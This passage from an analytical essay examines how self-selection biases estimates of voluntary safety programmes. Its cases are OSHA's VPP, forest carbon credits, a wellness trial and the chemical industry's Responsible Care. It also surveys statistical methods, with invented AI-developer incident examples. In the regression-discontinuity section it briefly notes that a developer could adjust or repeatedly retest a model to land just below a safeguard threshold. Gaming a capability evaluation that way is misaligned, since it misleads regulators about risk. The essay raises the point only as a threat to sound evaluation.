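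Firms may also join because the programme suits them unusually well. This does not bias an estimate of the programme's effect on participants, but it makes that estimate a poor guide to what a mandate would achieve.

When a programme has a demanding entry standard, a site may halve its injuries to qualify. The programme caused that improvement, but it happened before the site joined. An evaluator who compares the years just before and just after admission will miss it and underestimate the programme's effect.

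Departures also distort the average. In the invented industry, about a tenth of members would have 6 or more injuries in the year after admission. If those sites left before reporting their figures, the remaining members would average 2.1 injuries instead of 2.6, and the programme's apparent benefit would rise from 1.4 to 1.9 injuries prevented per site. GAO identified 30 VPP member sites where a worker had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five withdrew voluntarily, and 17 stayed in until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths.

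VPP has been slow to remove poor performers. GAO found that 12% of sites in OSHA's 2007 summary had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported a rate of 10.0 where the average was 2.4. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 9% of members had above-average injury rates and that OSHA's policy could let them stay for up to six years. Both reviews rightly treated this as a failure of oversight. Slow removal also means the members' average includes some bad records that a stricter programme would have removed, so their apparent safety is inflated less than the written rules would suggest.

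Good performers can leave too, which lowers the estimate. The 2026 manual creates an "Emeritus" distinction for former members that held Star status for at least 25 consecutive years. If many of the safest sites moved to it and stopped filing annual figures, the average for the remaining members would worsen even though no site's safety had changed.

Members also report their own injury figures, and they have a reason to keep them low. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's rate requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. OSHA is supposed to check the figures on its visits, but in almost 80% of cases its regional offices had not obtained the approval needed to see workers' medical records. In the invented industry, if members recorded only four injuries in five, the 2.6 would be recorded as 2.1, which would have the same effect on the estimate as the departures.

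GAO compared the figures sites had reported with those OSHA's staff recorded on visits for the same period. Data were missing for 43% of the 184 sites in the sample, and 35% of the remaining sites had discrepancies. One site had reported a rate of zero when OSHA's visit found 1.7. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General later compared the figures behind OSHA's statistics with OSHA's visit reports for 63 sites and found that 38 differed by half or more. Those sites were not chosen at random, so the share may be different across the programme. Errors that ran equally in both directions would leave the members' average roughly right, but pressure on workers would push it down.

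Injuries can also drop out of a site's record when they happen to contract workers. Members count injuries to contract workers they supervise in their own injury rates, but they report separately on contractors who supervise their own staff. A site that hands its most dangerous work to such a contractor can lower its rate without making anyone safer. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017) concluded that OSHA needed better information to identify members where contract workers had died.

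Membership can also lead sites to record injuries more honestly. If Simon and colleagues are right that sites start logging more injuries when they prepare to apply, then members record a larger share of their injuries than other firms do, and their true advantage over the industry is larger than it looks.

### The comparison nobody made

GAO mainly criticised OSHA for never comparing members with similar sites outside the programme. GAO had already recommended an evaluation in 2004, but it judged the findings of Gallup's survey, published the following year, unreliable because only 46% of the 834 sites responded, nobody checked the injury data they supplied, and the analysis did not account for other influences on injury rates.

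OSHA officials acknowledged the survey's limitations but told GAO that they did not need another evaluation, because the members' low injury rates were the best measure of the programme's effectiveness. That reasoning is circular, because members need low rates to join. In its formal reply, OSHA agreed to improve its records and oversight. It maintained that injury rates "must be a meaningful part of any program evaluation", and said it would look for other measures and include GAO's analysis in a broader review.

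Four years later, OSHA replied to the Inspector General that a member with an above-average injury rate is not necessarily failing to protect its workers, which is reasonable. In the invented industry, a low-rate site has 4 or more injuries in one year out of seven through bad luck alone, so expelling sites after a single bad year would punish many careful ones. For the same reason, a low rate at one site is equally weak evidence that membership protected its workers.

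The official reviews that followed did not make the missing comparison either. The Center for Public Integrity (2011), a group of investigative journalists, reported that OSHA had not redone the study and had no plans to. GAO closed all its recommendations as implemented after an OSHA working group produced 34 of its own in August 2012, many of them about monitoring. The Inspector General audited OSHA's controls and data in 2013 and 2017. These reviews covered how well OSHA runs the programme, but there is still no sound official estimate of how many injuries it prevents. Researchers have evaluated some other voluntary safety programmes with proper comparison groups, and statistical methods can make such groups more alike.

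OSHA, which runs the programme, gave members an extra advantage in 2008 by easing the entry rule. Until then, a site's three-year rate had to be below its industry's latest annual average. Since then, the rate has only had to be below the average for any one of the latest three years, so a site can choose the year in which its industry did worst. OSHA changed the rule because industry averages varied a lot from year to year, which is a fair reason, but it chose a generous solution.

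### Baselines drawn by the seller

OSHA takes its baseline from figures that another agency publishes, but sellers of forest carbon credits often made their own. A project developer agrees to protect a tropical forest and forecasts how much of it would disappear without the project. If less disappears, the developer can sell the difference as credits, which buyers use to offset their own emissions. The developer gains from a high forecast, because every hectare added to the predicted loss counts as a hectare saved. Buyers have little reason to object, since a generous supply keeps credits cheap.

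Satellites record deforestation inside and outside the projects, so researchers can check the forecasts against what happened elsewhere. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder, Sills and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) did this for 26 project sites in six countries. It compared each site with a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation resembled the project's, and used the later losses in that mix as the counterfactual. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than the developers claimed. For the projects with enough information to compare credits, the developers' forecasts implied about 89 million credits, and the comparison areas supported about 5.4 million, or 6%.

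Verra, the organisation that certifies most of these credits, disputed the method. It argued that the comparison areas did not reflect each project's local causes of deforestation, such as a new road or a nearby settlement, and that global satellite data can be inaccurate for particular forests. These objections have some merit, because an area that resembled the project in the past may face different pressures later. But such problems would cause errors in both directions, whereas the developers' forecasts were mostly too high. Verra has since adopted a new method under which developers no longer set their own baselines.

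Other researchers have found larger effects. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects at reducing deforestation and degradation in the moist tropics* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones, Balmford and colleagues, 2022) compared 40 projects in nine countries with similar forest elsewhere and found deforestation 47% lower in the projects' first five years. This is consistent with the evidence of inflated credits, because a project can halve deforestation and still claim to have prevented several times as much as it did. If 100 hectares would have disappeared without the project and 53 did, the project saved 47 hectares, but a project developer who had forecast a loss of 300 would claim 247.

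A wider review by Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), combined studies covering more than 2,300 projects, from forests to cooking stoves. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions in emissions. For avoided deforestation the figure was about 25%, well above West and colleagues' 6%.

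A company arguing against compulsory safeguards gains from a low baseline, because a law could prevent fewer incidents if few would happen without the safeguards. The same AI developer might give a high estimate of Y0 when it describes its voluntary work and a low one when it opposes a bill. Outsiders would find either estimate harder to check than a forecast of forest loss, because satellites record forest loss but no comparable record covers incidents at every other developer.

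## How far can statistics remove self-selection?

An evaluator who cannot randomly assign developers to adopt a safety process can still look for a fairer comparison than the industry average. Several statistical methods estimate Y0 from observed outcomes, but each is right only if a particular assumption holds.

The test case is the invented developer from earlier, scaled up tenfold. Its 1,000 deployments have 40 incidents and would have had 100 without its safety process, while 1,000 deployments elsewhere have 160. The process therefore prevents 60 incidents, but simply comparing the developer with deployments elsewhere gives 120.

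### Matching and regression on observed traits

Suppose some deployments are chatbots and others are agents, which act on other computer systems and cause more incidents. The developer runs 700 chatbots and 300 agents. Elsewhere, 400 chatbots had 16 incidents (4%) and 600 agents had 144 (24%). Matching compares deployments that have the process with deployments of the same kind that lack it. At the rates seen elsewhere, the developer's mix would have had 700 × 0.04 + 300 × 0.24 = 100 incidents, so the estimate is 60 averted, which is correct. Regression has the same aim, but uses a formula to predict incidents from a deployment's traits and whether it has the process. It works better than matching when there are many traits, but the formula must have roughly the right shape.

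Matching works here because the type of deployment is the only relevant difference. In general, matching requires that deployments with the same observed traits have the same average Y0 whether or not they have the process. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) formally states this condition, usually called unconfoundedness, and a second one called overlap. Overlap means that 0 < Pr(process | x) < 1 for every combination of traits x, so each kind of deployment exists both with and without the process.

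A developer's safety programme can easily break both conditions. Suppose the developer also has unusually careful engineers, and without the process its incident rates would have been 3% for chatbots and 13% for agents. Y0 would then be 21 + 39 = 60 incidents, and the process would have averted only 20. The matched estimate would still be 60 averted, because the evaluator would see the same numbers. Overlap fails when everyone comparable has the safeguard. All twelve developers in METR's comparison have measures against misuse, so there is no similar company without them to compare against.

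One check is to compare the matched groups on something the process cannot have affected, such as incidents in the year before it began. If the groups already differed then, the matching did not account for some difference between them. If they did not, the result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence when incidents are rare, because a real difference may not show up in a single year.

### Difference-in-differences

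An evaluator who suspects that the developer was always more careful can compare changes instead of levels:

**Estimate** = (participants after − participants before) − (others after − others before)

Say the developer had 90 incidents in the year before it adopted the process and 40 in the year after, while incidents elsewhere rose from 150 to 160. The estimate is (40 − 90) − (160 − 150) = −60, or 60 fewer incidents. Adding and subtracting the participants' unseen Y0 in the later year shows what the formula measures:

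Estimate = **effect on participants** + (change in participants' Y0 − change in others' Y0)

The bracket is zero if the parallel-trends assumption holds, meaning that without the process, the participants' incidents would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's. Here it means that the developer's 90 incidents would have risen to 100. A lasting difference between the groups, such as better engineers, cancels out because it is present both before and after.

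The method does not remove a difference that arises at the same time as the process. If the developer released a much more capable model in the year it adopted the process, its incidents might have risen to 130 without the process. The process would then have averted 90 incidents, but the method would estimate 60. If the developer adopted the process after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean would make the method overestimate the effect. More thorough recording after adoption makes the process look less effective.

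The usual check on parallel trends is to compare the two groups over several years before adoption. If their incidents moved together for five years, the assumption becomes more believable, although a new model can still end the pattern in the sixth. The estimate also depends on whether incidents are assumed to change by the same number or the same percentage in both groups. If incidents elsewhere had doubled from 150 to 300, an equal rise in number would take the developer from 90 to 240, but an equal percentage rise would take it only to 180. With 40 incidents observed, the estimated number averted would be 200 or 140. For AI incidents, which may grow quickly from very different starting points, the data may not show which assumption is right.

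### Instrumental variables

Sometimes an outside event pushes some developers towards a safety process for reasons unconnected with their risk. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to developers that adopt the process, but only in states where its paperwork happened to be ready. In those states, 60% of 1,000 deployments have the process and there are 106 incidents. In the other states, 20% of 1,000 have it and there are 130. The evaluator compares all the deployments in one set of states with all those in the other, whether or not they adopted, and divides by the difference in adoption:

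**Effect per deployment** = (130 − 106) ÷ (600 − 200) = 24 ÷ 400 = 0.06 incidents averted

An insurer's discount for adopting the safety process can serve as an instrument. It must not be related to risk in any other way, and it must affect incidents only by changing who adopts the process, which is called the exclusion restriction. If the insurer also sends its own inspectors to the developers it covers, the estimate would wrongly credit the process with the inspectors' effect. Even a valid instrument measures the effect only for deployments that adopted the process because of the discount. The most careful developers would have adopted it anyway, and the most reckless would have refused even with the discount, so the estimate may not apply to either group.

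*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes several of these methods for the related question of whether more automation leads to more harm when an AI system fails. One candidate instrument is the arrival of a cloud provider's machine-learning service in a region. That would encourage automation, but it might also bring in inexperienced customers who have more incidents at any level of automation.

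An evaluator can check an instrument by looking at developers whose choice it could not have changed, such as those too large to use this insurer. If their incidents also differ between the two sets of states, something other than the discount is causing the difference.

### Regression discontinuity

Many safety programmes have a cutoff. Suppose a developer's monitor gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and staff review every account scoring 80 or more. Accounts scoring 79 and 80 are nearly alike, but staff review only those at 80. If 2,000 accounts at 79 cause 30 incidents and 2,000 at 80 cause 18, the review probably averted about 12 incidents among the accounts at 80. In practice, evaluators use a wider range of scores and estimate the change in incident rate at the cutoff after allowing for the trend on each side.

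The comparison is valid if harm without the review would have changed smoothly through the cutoff. It fails when people can control which side they land on. A developer whose policy requires stronger safeguards above a certain test score could adjust a model, or repeat the test, until the model scored just below. Researchers can check for this by counting the cases on each side, since a cluster just below the cutoff suggests manipulation. A developer also has far fewer models than accounts, and perhaps only one or two near a capability threshold.

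Srivastava and Sah suggest using legal cutoffs, such as the European Union's stricter oversight rules for high-risk AI systems. Developers have a reason to keep their products out of that category, so the same check would matter there. Any result also applies only near the cutoff, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of review on accounts scoring 99, where reviewers may prevent most of the harm.

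### Synthetic control

When a single developer adopts a process, an evaluator can build a comparison from a weighted average of developers that did not. West and colleagues did this for the forest projects. Here the invented figures are incidents per million users:

| | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 8 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Developer A | 6 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
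| Developer B | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Two thirds A, one third B | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The mixture matches the adopter's record exactly for three years, then reaches 16 incidents per million users when the adopter has 9, so the estimate is that the process averted 7 incidents per million users. This is right if the weights that fitted the past would also have fitted the adopter's next year without the process. Three years is a short record for judging that, because some mixture may fit it by luck.

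The weights normally have to be positive and add up to one, so if the adopter has the most capable models and more incidents than anyone else, no weighted average of the others will match it. The estimate will also be wrong if A and B copy parts of the process, or if users the adopter blocks move to A or B.

A common check is to pretend that each of the other developers was the adopter and repeat the calculation. The real adopter would have the largest gap among eleven developers by chance about one time in eleven, or 9%. With only A and B for comparison, the chance would be one in three. Few developers make the most capable models, so even a large effect would be hard to tell from luck.

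### A wellness programme analysed in two ways

Evaluators can test these adjustments where an experiment has already given a trustworthy answer. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, did this with a programme meant to improve employees' health and cut medical costs. In 2016 they invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to complete a survey, and 4,834 did. They randomly offered 3,300 of these a place in the programme, with paid time off and cash rewards. The other 1,534 could not join. The programme consisted of a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and activities such as weight management and tai chi. In the first year, 56% of those offered a place completed the screening and the questionnaire.

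These participants already differed from the people who turned the offer down. In the 13 months before the programme, their medical costs were lower by $1,384 a year, about a quarter of the average. They visited the university's gyms more often, and the share who had entered the local marathon or its shorter races was 8.9 percentage points higher, against an average of 11.8%. But they also took more sick leave, and they were less likely to have either no medical costs or very high ones. It would therefore be only partly right to assume that volunteers were the healthiest employees.

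Jones and colleagues first analysed the data as an experiment. They compared everyone who was offered the programme with everyone who was not, and used the random offer as an instrument to adjust for those who declined. Because nobody in the control group could join, this estimates the effect on participants. They then analysed the same programme as an ordinary observational study, comparing participants with decliners among the 3,300 people who received offers. An algorithm chose which variables to adjust for from a long list that included earlier values of the outcomes, age, sex, race, salary, about two dozen survey answers on health and work, and combinations of these.

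| First-year difference for participants | Experiment | Ordinary comparison, unadjusted | Ordinary comparison, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | +$52 | −$137 | −$104 |
| Share entering the marathon or shorter races | −1.1 points | +5.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Gym visits per year | +0.8 | +3.5 | +2.2 |

None of the experimental estimates in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the ordinary comparison makes the programme look successful on all three measures. Adjustment removed more than half of the apparent effect on racing but only about a quarter of the apparent saving in medical costs, even though the researchers had data on each person's earlier medical costs, which is more than most evaluators have.

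The experiment's spending estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of $59. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a saving of about $64 a month to an extra cost of about $169. A modest saving therefore remains possible, but the adjusted saving of $104 lies outside even the 99% interval.

Jones and colleagues then compared their results with 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. Their 95% confidence intervals ruled out 94 of them, or 84%. Those 94 estimates may still have been right about their own programmes, which may have been better or served different workers. Self-selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the intervals also ruled out 21 of the 22 earlier estimates that came from randomised trials. Publication bias may be another cause. In the 40 studies that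 Jones and colleagues could test for it, statistically insignificant results seemed only about a third as likely to be published as significant ones.

### The critics and the reply

Dr. Goetzel objected that a different programme or a longer follow-up might have shown larger effects, that the article did not discuss cost, and that methods such as regression suit wellness programmes better than randomised trials do. Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study*, agreed that another programme might have produced different results. They pointed out that the article reported a cost of $271 per participant and calculated the return. They also replied that they had tried regression on their own data and it had given the wrong answer.

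After a second paper on the trial, Pesis-Katz and colleagues again raised the point about other programmes, citing an observational study that linked participation in one such programme to better heart health. Reif, Jones and Molitor (2020) replied in *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs* that such studies are unreliable because people who volunteer may be healthier to begin with, as they were in Illinois. The objection that the trial was too short is weaker than it was at first, because the trial still found no significant effect on spending after 30 months, and NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness* summarises clinical results that show no significant effect on measured physical health after 24 months.

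The critics are right that one disappointing programme does not discredit all the others. The reply about regression is stronger because it concerns the method, which failed on data where the answer was known, though this is only one failure. Better data on why people join might have closed more of the gap, but evaluators without an experiment cannot know when they have enough.

Adjusted estimates can also be too low. In *Go for the Silver?*, Cappers, Jin and colleagues compared common non-experimental methods with large randomised trials of time-of-day electricity pricing. Difference-in-differences and matching on the estimated probability of taking part both tended to underestimate the effect. So an evaluator cannot reduce every adjusted estimate by a standard amount.

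### Who stays when a programme becomes optional

Knowing who opts in to a programme helps an evaluator guess whether an estimate of its effect is too high or too low. Evaluators normally can't measure a programme's effect on the organisations that refuse it, but an American health policy accidentally made this possible.

Medicare, the public insurer for elderly and disabled people, usually pays separately for each service after a hip or knee replacement. In April 2016 it began a scheme that set one price for the operation and the following 90 days of care. Hospitals kept the difference if care cost less and, within limits, paid if it cost more. The scheme was compulsory for eligible hospitals in 67 randomly chosen metropolitan areas, and 104 other areas served as controls. From January 2018, Medicare made it optional in the 33 of the 67 areas with the lowest past costs, and 73 of the 279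 hospitals there stayed in.

In *Voluntary Regulation*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) compared the hospitals that stayed in the scheme with those that left. Before the scheme existed, patients had cost about $26,100 each at the hospitals that stayed and about $27,800 at those that left. A hospital whose costs were already low could profit from the fixed price without changing anything. Einav and colleagues call this selection on levels.

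They also looked for selection on slopes, in which the hospitals most able to improve are the most likely to stay. While the scheme was compulsory, it cut costs by an average of $791 per patient at the hospitals that later stayed and $665 at those that later left. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was clearer for spending on nursing facilities and similar care after discharge, which fell by $518 at the hospitals that stayed and $176 at those that left.

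An evaluator who saw only the optional scheme and compared stayers with leavers would have found a difference of about $2,400 if the old cost gap of about $1,600 had persisted. That is three times the scheme's real effect on the stayers, which was about $800. Safety programmes that reward a good record give organisations with few incidents a similar reason to join.

### When the first experiments overstate the effect

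Randomising within each organisation does not remove self-selection among the organisations that agree to an experiment. Allcott studied a programme in which the company Opower mails households tips on saving energy and a comparison of their use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 American electricity utilities had tested it in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The predicted savings were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error for a programme that the press credited with saving around 2% of energy use.

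The early utilities differed in ways that also made the programme work better. Many served richer and more environmentally minded customers, who were keener on such programmes and responded more to the letters. Utilities also tended to start with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Allcott doubted that even all 111 trials could give an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the sites also differed in ways that the data did not record.

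The same problem has had more serious consequences in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials found that surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials had accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Allcott describes a 1998 study by Wennberg and colleagues that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

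This means that the first AI developers to publish an experiment on a safeguard will probably not be typical. They may have the best engineers to build it, or they may already suspect that it works. Allcott still sees value in experiments, because in the energy programme, trials at other sites predicted a site's results better than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself.

### When no assumption is defensible

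An evaluator who distrusts all these assumptions can still calculate the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as worst-case bounds. The 1,000 deployments with the process had 40 incidents. Suppose that each deployment can have at most one. Without the process, they would have had between 0 and 1,000 incidents, so the process averted between −40 and 960, where −40 means that it caused all 40.

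That range is too wide to be useful, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions. Even weak assumptions narrow it. If the process does no harm overall, it averted at least 0 incidents. If the developer's deployments are no riskier than those elsewhere, they would have had at most 160 incidents without the process, so it averted at most 120. The range is now 0 to 120, and the 120 from the earlier simple comparison is now the upper limit. A developer with unusually dangerous models could not use that limit, because the second assumption would not hold.

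Bounds also account for missing reports. If up to half of the incidents in each group went unrecorded, the true totals would be between 40 and 80 with the process and between 160 and 320 without it. The gap could be anywhere from 80 to 280 incidents.

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, starts from the observed difference and measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain it away. For a risk ratio RR, meaning the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

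**E-value** = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, RR = 160 ÷ 40 = 4, so the E-value is 4 + √12, or about 7.5. If a hidden factor were 7.5 times as common among deployments without the process, it would also have to multiply the risk of an incident by about 7.5 to account for the whole difference. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other.

A large E-value does not mean that the estimate is accurate. In this example, the type of deployment would be a hidden factor if the evaluator had not recorded it. Agents are twice as common elsewhere (60% against 30%) and have six times the risk of chatbots (24% against 4%). This factor is too weak to explain the whole ratio of 4, but it would double the estimate of incidents averted, from 60 to 120. The E-value also does not account for chance unless the evaluator applies it to the edge of the confidence interval. With only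 100 deployments in each group, and 4 and 16 incidents, the interval for the ratio starts at about 1.4, which has an E-value of only about 2.1. A hidden factor of that strength is easy to imagine.

Srivastava and Sah propose applying Manski's bounds and E-values to AI incident data. They point out that public collections such as the AI Incident Database mostly capture highly visible events, so they would use the bounds to show how far unreported incidents could change a result. They would use E-values to show how strong a hidden difference between deployments would have to be to explain away the result. Their proposal concerns the level of automation, not safety programmes, and they have not yet tried it on real data. They estimate that a credible study would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. It would also need a count of all the deployments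 from which the incidents came, because an incident database leaves out deployments where nothing went wrong, and the risk ratio cannot be calculated without them.

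## What did controlled studies of voluntary safety programmes find?

The closest precedents for an AI developer's safety work are programmes in which companies voluntarily adopted safety rules and outside records showed how many accidents they had. The best-studied is in the American chemical industry. Economists have tested it since 2000 using matching, instrumental variables and difference-in-differences, and their estimates range from a large reduction in accidents to none.

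### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

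King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes require companies to follow these practices but don't specify the results. For example, the pollution code calls for continuing reductions in waste without naming an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study it had never expelled a company for falling short.

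Members of the programme therefore did not necessarily do much. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine. The estimates below measure the effect of membership, not of the safety practices themselves. If half the members changed nothing, an average reduction of 10% would mean a reduction of about 20% at the plants that adopted the practices.

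The American Chemistry Council reports that, as of 2024, its members' worker safety record was more than four times better than US manufacturing's and almost three times better than the chemical industry's overall. If membership explained all of the second difference, members would have avoided nearly two thirds of the injuries they would otherwise have had. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one OSHA uses for its own programme. The Council also says it does not verify the data its members submit.

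### One set of accidents, three answers

Federal accident records are less favourable to member plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, linked these records to 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers had to report. Member plants had such an accident in 1.59% of plant-years (one plant observed for one year), compared with 1.12% for other plants.

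The two comparisons do not contradict each other. The association counts all recordable injuries per worker in recent years, while Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted only serious accidents, per plant. Member plants were probably larger, with more people to injure and more equipment to fail. In Li and colleagues' data for 1995 to 2010, the average member plant released more than twice as much toxic material into the air as the average non-member.

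Finger and Gamper-Rabindran then estimated what the members' accident rate would have been without the programme. They used two methods. One matched member plants with similar non-members, and the other used an instrument to allow for differences that the data did not record. The middle column for matching is the members' observed rate, and the first column adds back the accidents that matching credits to the programme:

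| Method | Accidents per 100 member plants a year without the programme | With it | Averted per 100 plants | Averted a year at 1,037 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with non-members | 1.12 | 1.59 | −0.47 | −5 |
| Matching | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Instrument | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 | 31 |

Depending on the method, the programme could therefore have caused 5 accidents a year, averted 7 or averted 31. The prevented fraction is 29% with matching and 69% with the instrument. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran valued each accident at $26 million, an estimate of property damage from other studies of chemical and petrochemical accidents. At that value, the programme saved about $180 million or $800 million a year. The calculation leaves out deaths, so the $26 million suits an explosion better than a fatal fall, which may damage no property.

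Both annual totals are probably too high for a simpler reason. They use all 1,037 plants that appear as members at any point in the data, but members' 7,929 plant-years average only about 570 plants a year if membership is spread over all 14 years, or 660 if it began in 1990. With those averages, the instrumental-variable estimate implies 17 to 20 averted accidents a year and the matching estimate implies about 4, unless many plants were operating in years that the data miss.

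### Is the instrument credible?

The instrument is the share of a firm's reported toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act required plants that emitted these pollutants to install strict controls, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, which also asked its members to cut pollution. A firm that already had to make these cuts would pay little extra to join and would gain good publicity, so a high share should make joining more likely. In the data, a higher share was strongly associated with joining.

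The share must also have no other connection with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three arguments for this. Pollution controls such as incinerators treat gases on their way out of the plant, while accident prevention depends on measures such as machine guards and pressure checks. Separate agencies regulate emissions and workplace safety, with little coordination. The illnesses these pollutants cause take years to appear, so they would not show up as sudden deaths or hospital admissions.

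These arguments are reasonable, but they leave out the chemicals. Toluene and methanol are both flammable and on the list of hazardous air pollutants. A firm with a high share may therefore run different processes and have a different fire risk from a firm with a low share. The study controls for how much toxic material a plant releases, which removes some, but perhaps not all, of this difference.

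Later data also raise doubts about the first step. Li and colleagues used the same share as one of several instruments but expected the opposite effect, reasoning that firms already paying for strict controls would not want the cost of another programme. Their estimate was negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An instrument can be valid whether it raises or lowers membership, but if two teams studying the same industry expect opposite effects and find opposite signs, it is unclear why the share affects membership at all. That makes it hard to argue that the reason is unrelated to accidents.

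Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the same model to estimate Y0, the accident rate without the programme, for all 304 accidents and for a subset of 212 that involved process safety or a breach of rules related to the programme's codes. The estimate was 4.31 accidents per 100 member plants for all accidents and 6.70 for the subset. The rate for a subset cannot be higher than the rate for all accidents, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

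The model's estimate depends on members' plants having been far more dangerous than their recorded traits suggest. The model has one equation for whether a firm joins and another for whether a plant has an accident, and it allows the unrecorded causes of the two to be correlated. The correlation was positive, meaning that the firms that joined owned plants with more accidents than their recorded traits would predict. Some hidden danger of this kind is likely. But matching on recorded traits already doubles the members' baseline, from 1.12 to 2.25, and the hidden danger has to nearly double it again. The final estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, so a programme with no effect would produce an estimate this large up to a tenth of the time.

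I would put more weight on the matched estimate, although it probably misses some hidden danger and so may be too low. That estimate also may not hold for later years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) applied a similar two-equation model to 1995–2010 and found no significant effect of membership. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis on a smaller sample of more comparable plants. Membership was associated with more accidents in 1995–2004 and fewer in 2005–2010, but only the second result was significant at the 10% level.

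Li and colleagues suggest that Responsible Care helped early on and that the rest of the industry then caught up. If so, the programme may have kept preventing accidents at non-members too, and a comparison with non-members would miss that benefit. The data also fit the other possibility, that this kind of model is too unstable to give a reliable answer when accidents are so rare.

### Pollution did not fall

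Responsible Care was supposed to reduce pollution as well as accidents, but on pollution King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what was normal for its size and line of business. Members were dirtier than normal when the programme began. They also tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name.

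When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant. That analysis relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox also warned that members might look dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but hardly at all among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than members, perhaps because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to firms that had not joined.

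Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question using instrumental variables to account for which plants chose to join. They found that member plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. That increase was equivalent to about four years' progress, since pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year.

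One set of instruments relied on the fact that firms joined as a whole, while the pollution came from individual plants. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey has not directly changed how much that plant pollutes. The method fails if the company shares its new technology between plants, because the pressure in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana too.

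The earlier version found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some of its analyses. The published paper reports an increase of 15.1%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution on average.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because of what each costs the company. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can make one less likely with closer attention. Cutting emissions often takes expensive equipment, and the benefit goes mainly to the neighbours. If they are right, voluntary programmes work best against harms that the company would pay for anyway. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two outcomes in one industry, and the accident result is the less certain of the two.

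A programme can also benefit its members whether or not it makes their plants safer. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that accidents at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body.

### Did outside auditors make a difference?

From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Critics had long blamed the programme's weak results on the lack of outside checks, so the change was a good test of their explanation. Li and colleagues (2014) used difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. The 1,460 plants in their study had 150 serious accidents between 1995 and 2010.

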